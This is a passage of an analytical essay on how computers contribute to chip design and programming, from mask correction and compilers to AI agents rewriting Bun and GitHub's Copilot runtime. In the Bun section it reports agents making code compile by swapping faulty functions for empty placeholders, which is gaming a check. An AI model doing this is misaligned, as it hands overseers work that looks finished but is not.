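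Computational lithography is the largest computing job in chip manufacturing. Singh estimates in *TSMC and NVIDIA Transform Semiconductor Manufacturing With Accelerated Computing* that a typical set of masks takes at least 30 million hours of processor time, or about 3,400 years on a single processor. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, needs 89 masks, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA's cuLitho to Speed Up Computational Lithography for 2nm and Beyond*. The most advanced factories together use tens of billions of processor hours on masks every year.

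Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, who work at Nvidia and at the Belgian research centre IMEC, calculated what a factory would need to correct 30 mask layers a day. It would take 40,690 servers drawing 37.6 megawatts with ordinary processors, or 353 machines drawing 2.9 megawatts with Nvidia's H200 chips. They had to rewrite nearly all of the software, because simulating the optics was only about half of the work and speeding up that part alone could at best have roughly halved the total time. They used some of the saved computing for a more demanding correction, and the resulting masks tolerated a 35 per cent wider range of focusing error when IMEC used them to print on silicon.

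These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and gains in factories have been much smaller. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, improved either cost-effectiveness or turnaround time by 20 to 50 per cent when it moved this work to Nvidia's processors, according to Nvidia (2026), whereas in the calculation with IMEC the cost per layer fell by more than four-fifths. The work depends on computers whichever figure is right, since nobody is proposing to do it without them and the choice is between a very large number of older machines and a smaller number of newer ones.

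Singh also gives an example of a known technique held back by a lack of computing power. About two decades before he wrote, researchers had described inverse lithography, a better method that works backwards from the desired pattern to the ideal mask. For most of that time, chipmakers couldn't use it accurately on whole chips because the calculation took too long.

### The factory, and the machines on the designers' desks

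The masks go to a factory whose process has thousands of steps. TSMC feeds hundreds of thousands of measurements from those steps into statistical models to keep wafers as similar as possible, and uses image-recognition software to find defects a few nanometres across. It also uses Nvidia's chips to simulate the chemistry of new materials, on average 50 times faster than before. TSMC's use of these tools doesn't prove that it needs all of them. The company made advanced chips before it had this particular software, and a factory with a worse schedule would still produce chips. The case that new chips strictly depend on earlier computers is strongest for mask correction and the design steps before it.

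Chip companies have long used existing computers to design new ones. IBM used computers in the late 1950s to document the design of its 700 series, according to the Computer History Museum's *Computer Aided Design Tools Developed for ICs*. By 1966 its engineers were drawing circuits on screens, and software was checking the circuits and converting them into mask patterns. Spirakis (1999), in *Designing for Success*, counted more than 100 programs that Intel needed to design and test a microprocessor. Intel's engineers were eager to design the 486 on machines that contained the 386, and the Pentium on machines that contained the 486. They also linked the company's workstations around the world so that simulations could run on sleeping colleagues' computers.

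But the 386 team had worked on an IBM mainframe, and the 486 team moved to its own workstations only late in the project. Intel could have kept using other companies' computers. A new chip depends on enough computing power, which any recent generation of computers can usually provide.

### How a compiler compiles itself

Software develops through a similar loop. A compiler is a program that translates other programs from a language people can read, such as C, into the numeric instructions that a processor carries out. Most C compilers are themselves written in C or its successor C++. This seems impossible, because running the first one would already have required a C compiler.

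The way out is to write the first compiler in something more primitive. Kelly, in *Bootstrapping compilers*, traces one such chain for students at Imperial College London:

1. Dennis Ritchie writes a C compiler by hand in the assembly language of the PDP-11, a computer of the 1970s. Each line of assembly language stands for one machine instruction, so turning it into numbers is simple enough to do with a manual.
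2. Programmers at AT&T write a new compiler, PCC, in C. An earlier C compiler, such as Ritchie's, translates it into a program that runs.
3. Other programmers write GCC, also in C, which can translate C++ as well. An existing C compiler translates GCC.
4. A third group writes Clang in C++. An existing C++ compiler, such as GCC, translates Clang, which can from then on translate its own later versions.

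Nobody working on Clang today has to write machine instructions for it, but the chain of compilers behind it began with hand-written code. Lisp, one of the oldest programming languages, also depended on hand-written code at first. John McCarthy initially used Lisp as a notation for writing functions, which people then translated into assembly language by hand. One of these functions evaluated Lisp expressions, and once somebody had translated it, the computer could run Lisp directly, according to NPTEL's *Introduction to compilers*.

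A compiler can also improve itself, up to a point. Suppose programmers write a new compiler that produces faster programs than the old one. They first translate it with the old compiler, which gives them a slow program that produces fast ones. Then they run the new compiler on its own text, and get a fast program that produces fast ones. If they do this a third time, they get an identical copy of the second result, which is how they check for mistakes. The speed-up happens once, and to get another, somebody has to think of a better way to translate. (Recompiling is also how a compiler moves to a new kind of processor. Programmers add the new processor's instructions to the text and translate it on the old machine, and the result runs on the new one.)

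### Taking something away

This evidence makes the dependence claim very secure for chips and nearly as secure for software, but its implications are less clear. Vinding is surely right that growth in 1950 would have turned negative without engines or telecommunications. Chip design would also go backwards today if all the computers disappeared, but the same would happen if all the engineers disappeared. People have to decide what a chip is for, write its description, choose the tests and judge what to do when they fail. Nvidia's chief scientist thinks AI is a long way from designing chips without people.

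Vinding accepts this. He describes the point as symmetric, says that both humans and machines are necessary, and locates the real disagreement in how large a contributor each of them is. The trouble is that taking something away completely can't measure the size of its contribution. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the rate of progress is

Pᵃ × T¹⁻ᵃ

where P is the number of people, T is the amount of tools and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.9, doubling the number of people raises the rate by 87 per cent, while doubling the tools raises it by 7 per cent. If a is 0.1, those two figures change places. Yet for either value of a, setting P or T to zero brings progress to a complete stop. The experiment has the same result in a world where people matter far more than tools and in a world where they matter far less. It would also rank electricity level with the engineers, since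 research stops without either.

The thought experiment refutes the view that human minds could have made progress at the same speed without their tools. Vinding's Model 1 is only the weaker claim that human cognitive abilities are the main driver and the main bottleneck. Testing that claim would require taking away a few of the people and a little of the technology, one at a time, and comparing the effects, for instance by asking how much slower Intel would be with a tenth fewer engineers, or with computers ten years out of date.

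### Could people rebuild the tools?

A defender of the researcher-centred view can reply that losing tools is different from losing people, because only people can rebuild what was lost. In Vinding's own example, growth resumes once people have reinvented the lost tools. The strength of this reply depends on how long the rebuilding takes, which varies greatly from tool to tool.

Compilers would be among the quickest tools to rebuild if they were lost. Harvey Mudd College's *Compiling a Piece of Paper* retells a story by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, about his colleague Doug McIlroy. McIlroy wanted a language called TMG, so he wrote a compiler for it on paper, in TMG itself. He then followed the compiler's instructions by hand, with the same piece of paper as the input, until he had a translation that a machine could run. Thompson went on to use TMG for the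 first compiler of B, the language from which C developed. So one good programmer can replace a missing tool by hand if the tool is small. Modern compilers run to millions of lines, and people would have to rebuild them through a series of simpler ones, as they did the first time.

People can also rebuild precision tools from crude ones. Nineteenth-century engineers made accurate flat surfaces without a flat surface to copy. They rubbed three metal plates against each other in pairs and scraped off the high spots. Two plates can fit together perfectly when one bulges and the other is hollow, but three plates can all fit one another only if they are all flat.

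Chips would take far longer. Going from the 4004's 2,300 transistors to Rubin's 336 billion took about 27 doublings over 55 years. Intel's processors typically had about four times as many transistors as the generation before, and at that rate the rebuilders would need some fourteen generations. Intel took three or four years over each. If the rebuilders could do one a year, knowing what they were aiming for, they would still need roughly fourteen years, and probably more, since they would also have to rebuild the factories and the equipment in them. They might manage bigger jumps, because they would know which ideas had worked and could skip failures such as the logic simulator that Intel's engineers tried on the 8086 in the 1970s and found useless. But they could not skip straight to a modern chip, because correcting its masks takes more computing than any early machine could supply.

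Engineers who lost their design software might find that they had forgotten how to begin designing a chip without it. Gelsinger and colleagues recall that Intel once wanted "tall, thin" designers, who understood a chip from its overall plan down to its transistors. Engineers have since become specialists, each with their own tools, and logic designers have in effect become programmers. Few of them have ever laid out a circuit by hand. Much of what the earlier generation knew is now in cell libraries and electronic design automation software, and would be lost with them.

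The reply about rebuilding is still correct as far as it goes. People without computers once produced computers, and no collection of computers has yet done the equivalent without people. That makes people the origin of the system, but it isn't evidence that they set its pace. Vinding points out that human brains are no bigger now than they were 20,000 years ago, and that some groups then had larger ones. Those people had much the same minds as we do and made almost no technological progress for thousands of years. But they also had far fewer people to learn from and much less knowledge to build on, so their example doesn't show that tools in particular were what they lacked.

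Losing the engineers and keeping the tools would also be a disaster, but perhaps a shorter one. The manuals, source code and working machines would remain, and other clever people could study them. If training replacements took ten or fifteen years, the delay would be about as long as the optimistic estimate for rebuilding the chips.

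## How much of chip design is automated

As with Nvidia's Rubin, software does nearly all of the work of designing a chip if the work is measured by transistors placed, but much less if it is measured by engineers' time.

Software can take over most of the work of chip design without reducing the hours that engineers work, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team needs 1,000 hours to design a small chip by hand: 900 to draw the layout and 100 to check that the chip works. Software then takes over the drawing, and the team uses the time saved to design a chip ten times as large. Drawing the larger chip by hand would have taken 9,000 hours, and checking it takes 1,000. Software now does 90 per cent of the work, measured by the hours it would have taken by hand, but the company still pays its engineers for 1,000 hours and pays for the software as well.

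The 90 per cent figure is probably the one most people have in mind when they ask about automation. It is the hardest to defend, because it compares the real design with one nobody would have attempted by hand. The chip industry's own estimates have the same weakness.

### What chips would have cost without better tools

Chip companies used to publish a joint forecast of the technology they would need. Its design chapters estimate what a chip would have cost to design if design methods had stopped improving. In ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001), the example is a handheld organiser's processor with 3 million gates, which cost about $15 million to design and would have cost $342 million without the advances since 1993. For a portable consumer device whose chip has 48.9 million gates, ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011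 Edition* (2011) estimates $25.7 million with the advances and $7.7 billion without them.

ITRS asked the market research firm Gartner/Dataquest to estimate how much a designer could complete in a year. The firm put the figure for 1990 at 4,000 gates, or about 16,000 transistors, and then estimated how far each later improvement had raised it:

| Year | Improvement | Gates per designer per year | Output multiplied by |
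|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Starting point | 4,000 | |
| 1993 | Design teams get their own placing and routing software | 5,550 | 1.4 |
| 1995 | Engineers who can take a block from description to layout | 9,090 | 1.6 |
| 1997 | Reuse of small blocks | 40,000 | 4.4 |
| 1999 | Reuse of large blocks | 56,000 | 1.4 |
| 2001 | One integrated set of software from synthesis to layout | 91,000 | 1.6 |
| 2003 | Integrated software for checking designs | 125,000 | 1.4 |
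| 2005 | Describing hardware and software together at a higher level | 200,000 | 1.6 |
| 2007 | Reuse of very large blocks | 600,000 | 3 |
| 2009 | Many identical cores on one chip | 1,200,000 | 2 |

ITRS estimated the design cost by dividing the chip's gates by the output per designer, then multiplying the result by the yearly cost of a designer and their software. The 2011 chip needed about 41 designer-years at 1.2 million gates a year, and would have needed about 12,200 at 4,000. Both cost estimates use the same yearly cost per designer, which works out at roughly $630,000. The $7.7 billion is therefore $25.7 million multiplied by 300, and the 300 comes entirely from the table.

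Only some of the rows describe software doing more of the design. The software improvements of 1993, 2001, 2003 and 2005 together account for a factor of about five, while reusing blocks and repeating identical cores account for a factor of about 37. Most of the gain therefore came from designing less of each chip from scratch. Software has to fit a reused block into the new chip and check the result, but people designed the block, and the table counts their work again each time it is reused.

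The 300 figure is doubtful for other reasons too. Nobody would have paid $7.7 billion to design a chip for a portable gadget. Companies would have made simpler chips, as ITRS acknowledged, and the loss would have been the value of the better ones. The starting point also included some automation, since Intel was already using software to lay out the control logic of the 486 in 1989.

Some of the figures also look like forecasts that nobody went back to check. In 2001, ITRS forecast a gain of 37.5 per cent in 2003 from an "intelligent testbench", which would automate more of the checking, and 60 per cent in 2005 from describing whole systems at a higher level. The 2011 edition gives exactly the same gains for those years, but it attributes the 2003 gain to a different kind of checking software and moves the intelligent testbench to 2012, again with a gain of 37.5 per cent.

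According to Semico's *DAC 2011* (2011), people at that year's Design Automation Conference complained that the cost chart relied on one company's inputs and showed a single design. A Japanese working group had put output per designer in 1999 at six to twelve times the Gartner/Dataquest figure. ITRS was also arguing that the industry invested too little in design technology, so it had a reason to emphasise the cost of going without it. But even if the factor of 300 were ten times too large, designers in 2011 would still have finished 30 times as many gates a year as in 1990.

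In the same cost model, a designer in 1990 cost $181,568 in salary and overheads and $99,301 in software, so people accounted for 65 per cent of the total. Salaries then rose faster than software prices, and the model puts people's share at about 67 per cent by 2001. In 2011 ITRS noted that it was still growing. So the machines' share of the work, measured by cost, fell slightly even though output per designer rose enormously.

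### The design productivity gap

The number of transistors that fit on a chip was growing faster than designers' ability to use them, a problem ITRS called the design productivity gap. By its figures, output per designer grew by about 31 per cent a year between 1990 and 2011, whereas doubling the number of transistors every two years means growth of 41 per cent a year. Over 21 years, the number of transistors would grow about 1,450-fold but output per designer only 300-fold, so a chip that used them all would take almost five times as much labour to design.

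Companies closed part of the gap by reusing blocks and by having software turn written descriptions into gates and layouts. Larger teams covered much of the rest. Intel's 486 needed about 100 people, whereas a leading-edge chip now takes hundreds of people 18 to 36 months and costs well over $400 million, according to Krishna, Krishna and Chin's *Design Conductor* (2026). The three work at Verkor, which builds an AI agent for chip design.

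Gate counts also tend to overstate output. A designer who puts sixteen copies of a core on a chip instead of eight has doubled the gates without doing twice as much designing, and customers may not get twice the value. ITRS cited an industry rule of thumb that the number of transistors grows exponentially while their usefulness grows only linearly.

In 2011, ITRS expected designers to produce 95 million gates each per year by 2025. At that rate, designing all 336 billion transistors in Nvidia's Rubin, or about 84 billion gates, would take fewer than 900 designer-years. Nvidia's 15,000 engineer-years cover six chips, and probably a lot of software and systems work too, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they give little sign that the gap has closed.

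### Google's placement program

By the 2010s, software had been placing small standard cells for decades, but people still spent months arranging macros, which are larger ready-made components, mostly memory. Design software sometimes took 72 hours to evaluate one arrangement. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to place 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 squares, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ states in the game of Go.

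Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, treated the task as a game that a program could learn by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries many moves and gets a score. Their program, which Google later named AlphaChip, handles one block of a chip at a time:

1. A neural network takes in a list of the block's components and the wires between them.
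2. The network places the macros on a grid one by one, choosing only among squares where the macro would not break the limits on crowding.
3. A conventional method then places the small cells in groups. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected parts together, as Google's *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains.
4. The program gets a score, which is −(wire length + 0.01 × congestion + 0.01 × density). It gets no score for the earlier moves.
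5. Training adjusts the network so that moves leading to better scores become more likely, and the program starts again.

The program trained on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then on each new block for up to six hours. The researchers compared it with human designers on five blocks of Google's AI chip, the TPU. On all five, the slowest signals in the program's layouts missed their deadlines by less than those in the human layouts. The program's layouts had shorter wires on three blocks and used less power on three. The researchers called the results "superior or comparable" to human work, which fits these numbers.

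Other researchers soon questioned whether the learning was responsible for the improvement. In 2022 a second group at Google argued that simulated annealing, the method Intel had borrowed from Berkeley in the 1980s, did better when properly tuned. Google declined to publish that study. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the missing parts of the program outside Google and also found that annealing beat the program.

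Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the outside group had not tested their method. They said the group had skipped the practice on other blocks, which they compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. The group had also used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience and half as many graphics processors, stopped training too early, and tested on older kinds of chip. They added that *Nature* had investigated the complaints and upheld their paper, and that Igor Markov, a prominent critic and a co-author of the unpublished Google study, worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

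Cheng and his colleagues then repeated their tests to address these objections. They used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, gave it ten times as many experience-gathering processes as before and twice the recommended training, and added designs for a 7-nanometre process. The team still found that annealing and human experts did better than AlphaChip while using much less computing. They also reported that, as of November 2025, Google had not released all of its code and data.

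The outside evidence is stronger for the public version of the program, since anyone with the right software licences can rerun those tests. It doesn't settle how well the program works inside Google, where it can be trained on confidential designs. The outside group wanted to test the original claims, so it also left out a newer option that combines Google's program with another placement method.

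Google uses the program in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues count 10 AlphaChip layouts in a 2020 TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in Trillium, as well as seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google says that the wires in these blocks were 3.2 per cent shorter than in human layouts at first and 6.2 per cent shorter in Trillium, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*. The chip designer MediaTek has extended the program for its own chips, according to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*. Designers who use the open-source version start from its macro placements and refine them by hand, according to *A2Perf* (2025).

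AlphaChip makes little difference to the share of chip design that is automated, whoever is right about its quality. Mirhoseini and her colleagues thought the method could save thousands of hours of work on each generation of chips. At 2,000 hours a year, saving 10,000 hours would save five engineer-years, and one generation can take thousands of engineer-years. If simulated annealing is better, then existing software could already do the job.

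Commercial design software also uses machine learning, and in more places. In 2023 an executive at Synopsys said that companies had put more than 300 chips designed with its AI tools into production, and another reported productivity gains of 30 to 50 per cent in early trials of an AI assistant. Both figures come from Synopsys itself and are reported in New Atlas' *Singularity alert* (2024). The number of chips doesn't measure how much of each design the AI did.

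### Agents that take a design from specification to layout

The last improvement in ITRS's forecast, due in 2025, was a specification so precise that software could design and check the whole chip from it. AI agents came close to this in 2026, though only for small designs. These agents are language models that plan the work, write the hardware description, run the design software and use the results to correct mistakes.

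Krishna and colleagues say that Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, turned a 219-word document into the finished layout of a simple processor in 12 hours, without human help along the way. The agent wrote a design, built and tested each part, and then ran the whole processor alongside a trusted simulator to look for differences. It traced one difference to a bug that let the processor run instructions it should have cancelled after a jump. Once the tests passed, it used timing reports to redesign the slow parts.

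In simulation, the processor ran at 1.48 gigahertz, a little short of the 1.6 that the engineers had asked for, and was about as fast as a cheap Intel processor from 2011. The layout is a square 70 micrometres wide, about the width of a hair. It was designed for an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, and no factory has made the chip.

Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) described a much larger job. The agent spent 80 hours designing an accelerator for language models, based on a compression method that Google had published as mathematics. Some people had objected that the first processor was easy because the model might have seen similar ones online. The Verkor team considered this objection specious, and it knew of no existing hardware for the new method. The accelerator has 5,129 arithmetic units, and the agent fitted it to an FPGA, a chip whose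 circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. But the team had too few computers to simulate the accelerator on anything longer than a very short text.

These are a company's claims about its own product, but academics have reported something similar. In *ChipOmni*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a plain-language description of a processor. Without further human help, the agent produced a layout for a small system built around that processor, and the layout passed the physical checks required before manufacture. Those checks show that a factory could make the chip, but not that it would do what its buyers want.

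The established suppliers are moving in the same direction. Cadence and Siemens both launched agents for design and checking in February, according to *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026). *Agent-Orchestration in Autonomous Chip Design* (2026) predicts that fully autonomous design will be tens to hundreds of times faster than design with people involved, but presents this as an opinion. Verkor forecasts a smaller speedup, with the most complex chips taking 3 to 6 months instead of 18 to 36.

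### What engineers still do

Engineers choose a chip's architecture, meaning what kind of chip to build and how to divide up its work. Yervant Zorian, the chief architect at Synopsys, told New Atlas in 2024 that AI would not suggest big architectural decisions, such as replacing a car's 200 chips with a single one. Verkor's team described its late-2025 agent as more of a tireless implementer than a true designer. By spring 2026, the team says, it could choose an accelerator's structure, though people had still decided that the accelerator was worth building and which chip it should run on.

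Engineers also make the trade-offs, since a chip can't be as fast and as small as possible while also using as little power as possible. The 219-word document included a limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction. Without that line, the agent sometimes produced a much worse processor. For the accelerator, the engineers specified that the arithmetic units could ignore invalid data, which saves circuitry but is safe only if the designer knows how customers will use the chip. Krishna and colleagues found that the agent sometimes set itself overly ambitious goals, such as too high a clock speed.

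Most of the remaining effort goes into verification, which means checking that the design does what it should. In 2001, the ITRS reported that verification engineers outnumbered design engineers by two to one on microprocessor teams. Verkor's team wrote that many estimates put verification at over half of total spending. If so, agents that did everything else for free would cut the total by less than half. Agents have the same problem, since verification and timing used more of Design Conductor's budget than anything else.

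Agents are also weaker at writing checks than at writing circuits. Wang and colleagues had ChipOmni write formal statements of how 83 real designs should behave, then planted bugs in the designs. The statements caught 18 per cent of the bugs, compared with 10 per cent for the language model alone. In another experiment, the agent's test programs agreed with an expert's about which faulty designs to reject in only half of cases on the first attempt, though that experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

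Finally, somebody has to sign off the design and commit the money. A set of masks for the newest process costs more than $30 million, by Verkor's estimate, and a company can't fix a bug in a finished chip with a patch. The Verkor team found that human review became the main bottleneck once the agent could handle large jobs. Their only remedy so far was to have engineers think through the limits on speed, power and size before the agent started.

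## How much of software development is automated

Compilers automated part of programming, as layout software later automated part of chip design. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), by John Backus and his colleagues at IBM, describes one of the earliest compilers and a programmer who used it after a one-day course in its language. He wrote a job in four hours as 47 statements, which the compiler turned into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. He estimated that coding it by hand would have taken three days. Measured by the number of instructions, the job was about 95 per cent automated. Yet hardly anyone today would count the compiler when estimating how much programming machines do.

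### The automation that nobody counts any more

Machines have taken over other parts of programming just as thoroughly. One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes its development in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

A program has to release the memory it takes from the computer. If it doesn't, it gradually uses up the machine's memory, and if it releases the same memory twice, it may crash. Bun's developers first wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers write the clean-up code everywhere it is needed, and they repeatedly had to fix mistakes in that code. The compiler for another language, Rust, adds most of the clean-up code automatically, and it detects many of these mistakes and rejects the code that contains them.

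Computers also do much of the checking. On a Linux machine, Bun's test suite runs about 60,000 tests, which together make 1.4 million comparisons between what the program did and what it should have done. A fuzzer, a program that feeds other programs huge numbers of generated inputs, runs day and night to look for crashes.

Finally, Bun relies on open-source code that its developers didn't write, including its database and encryption software and the engine that runs JavaScript, which comes from Apple's Safari browser. Anyone may copy open-source code for free. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated what it would cost to replace the most widely used packages. They counted the lines in each package, used a standard formula to convert lines into programmers' time, and multiplied by wages. Writing every package once would cost about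 $4.15 billion. If every firm that uses a package had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion, and firms would have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now.

The larger figure has the same weakness as the $7.7 billion chip, since no economy would pay to write the same package thousands of times. But the roughly 2,000-fold difference between the two figures gives an idea of how much copying contributes. People wrote most of the copied code, so it is hard to say whether to count its reuse as work done by machines or by people.

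### What "written by AI" means

The shares of AI-written code that companies announce generally leave all of this out, because they cover only new code. Companies also differ in what they count.

In June 2024 two Google engineers, Satish Chandra and Maxim Tabachnyk, reported in *AI in software engineering at Google* that 50 per cent of code characters came from AI suggestions. They divided the characters engineers had accepted from AI suggestions by the sum of those and the characters engineers had typed, ignoring pasted text. A suggestion therefore counts in full towards the AI's total even if the engineer then rewrites half of it. That October Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The two figures probably differ because they were counted in different ways.

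Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in April 2025 that software had written perhaps 20 or 30 per cent of the code in the company's repositories. Those repositories include decades of code from before such tools existed, so he presumably meant recent code.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), by October 2026 AI wrote most of the production code at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, but people still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. AI's share is therefore more than half measured by code written, but about 12 per cent measured by changes made without human involvement.

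That gap roughly fits the way programmers now use AI agents. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions with its agent, Claude Code, and found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Programmers who no longer type code still spend much of the week directing the agent that writes it. The agents can also work alone for long stretches, and at OpenAI a single run often lasts more than six hours. An engineer there can ask for an application to start in under 800 milliseconds, and the agent will run a private copy, time its startup, change the code and try again.

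### Bun, Copilot and 123 libraries

In May 2026 Sumner used Claude to translate Bun from Zig into Rust. Excluding comments, the old program had 535,496 lines. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers down as a guide.
2. Claude translated three files as a trial, and then all 1,448. Up to 64 copies worked at once. Two further copies reviewed each piece of work, with instructions to find faults in it.
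3. The Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.
4. The agents ran the existing tests and repaired the program until every test passed on all six kinds of machine that Bun supports.

This took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the story, but some of it is easy to check. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found signs of the unreleased version of Bun.

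Sumner made the large decisions, which were to translate everything at once and keep the old program's structure. He then watched the agents and changed their instructions when they went wrong. At one point they got the code to compile by replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, so he told the reviewing agents to reject such workarounds. He read a lot of the code himself, but nobody could read a million new lines in 11 days, so he mostly checked whether the reviewing agents were catching mistakes.

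He could do this only because Bun already had tests, written in a third language, that worked on both versions. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, some critics objected that the tests had changed to suit the new version and that the new version had faults the old one lacked. Sumner replies that nobody skipped or deleted a test, which does not rule out that some were edited. He acknowledges 19 new faults and says his team has fixed them all.

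The size of the saving again depends on the unit. Sumner estimates that 11 days of one engineer's work replaced three engineer-years, about 100 times as much labor. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, the saving in money is only about fivefold, because of the computing bill. The 11 days cover only the work up to the point when the new code replaced the old in Bun's repository. Nearly eight weeks and 11 rounds of security review later, ordinary users still had the Zig version, and the Rust version was available only as a preview.

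GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, used Copilot to rewrite, in the programming language Rust, the software that runs its Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), by the Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub, describes the project, which produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. Toub estimated that it took around $120,000 of AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). He thought a whole team would previously have needed a year or two.

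Toub had a team supporting him, although headlines credited the result to one engineer and $120,000, as Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. They replaced one component at a time through 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are merged. GitHub relied on automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The rest of the team kept adding features during the migration, according to Toub, whom Downie quotes in *Making the migration affordable* (2026). Toub's three weeks were only about a fifth of the elapsed time.

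The third job was to prove things about programs. Tests can try only some inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover every input within stated limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* that such proofs have often taken years of expert work. The best-known example, for the operating system core seL4, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries.

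According to *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report from РБК-Украина, Claude started with fuzz tests that programmers had already written for these libraries. These small programs pass generated input to a library and check whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into precise mathematical statements, then proved that 239 entry points into the libraries could not crash under the stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof, so nobody had to read them. Where Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version. One bug appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why years of testing had missed it.

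The guarantee covers only programs that do one thing at a time, on one kind of processor, in a simulated version of Linux. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. Claude did nearly all of the proving, but people had written the libraries, the fuzz tests and Rocq.

In each of these jobs, someone had already decided what counted as a correct result. Engineer's Codex argues that agents are especially good at rewriting programs because the old program serves as the specification, but that they miss behavior nobody had noticed in the old program. New products are harder because developers often discover what they want by trial and error.

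In an experiment by the software company Cursor, AI agents wrote about 1.3 million lines of a new web browser in six days, and the browser could open Google's home page. But Buntz (2026) reports in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor* that the browser used parts of existing browser software. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain one of those parts, called the code "a tangle of spaghetti". He thought its design could never support a real browser engine, though he favoured using AI for the job with people involved at every level.

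### More code than releases

Developers choose which large rewrites to attempt and write about the ones that went well, so measurements of ordinary programmers are a better guide to the average effect.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and developers later reversed no larger a share of them than before. This is fairly good evidence that the extra code was not junk. But the order also gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller requests, and reversals catch only the mistakes that somebody notices and thinks worth undoing. A constant share also means that the number of reversals doubled.

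Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

Both percentages could be true. Suppose writing code is 36 per cent of the work behind a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, a rise of 180 per cent. If everything else takes as long as before, each release takes about 77 per cent of the old time, so the number of releases rises by 30 per cent. The real explanation may differ, because developers may also have used AI on code that added little, and the 180 per cent is the top of a range.

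Developers' own impressions are a poor substitute for this kind of measurement. In 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards believed it had made them 20 per cent faster, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (Becker et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

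That result is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and published partial results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and newly recruited participants about 4 per cent less, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the figures were probably too low because many participants had left out of the trial the tasks they least wanted to do without AI, and AI is likely to help most on those tasks. METR reported that by November 2026 public models could complete half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, but these tasks had checkable answers.

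The first trial is still a reason to treat Sumner's and Toub's estimates with caution, because they too were guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. An error of 40 percentage points, like the one the programmers in the trial made, would make little difference to savings as large as theirs, but it could mean that a small estimated saving was really a loss.

### Between the code and the product

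The simplest reason that gains shrink is that somebody has to check the code. Danjou, in *I Shipped a Rust Binary. I Can't Write Rust*, describes moving his company's command-line program into Rust, which he could barely read. The AI wrote most of the code, and the review took a month. Checking also limits security work, where AI has become very good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, and that the limit was now how fast people could verify, disclose and repair them.

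Machines can also do much of the reviewing. Sumner gave most of it to other copies of Claude, and Rocq did all of it for the proofs. Theorem's *lf-lean* proposes that people define a correct result once for a whole class of tasks and let machines check every result against that definition. The company reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification when it used this approach to translate proofs from one formal language into another. The approach works well where somebody can write down what correct means. Much commercial software has no such definition, and its reviewers are partly deciding whether a change is a good idea.

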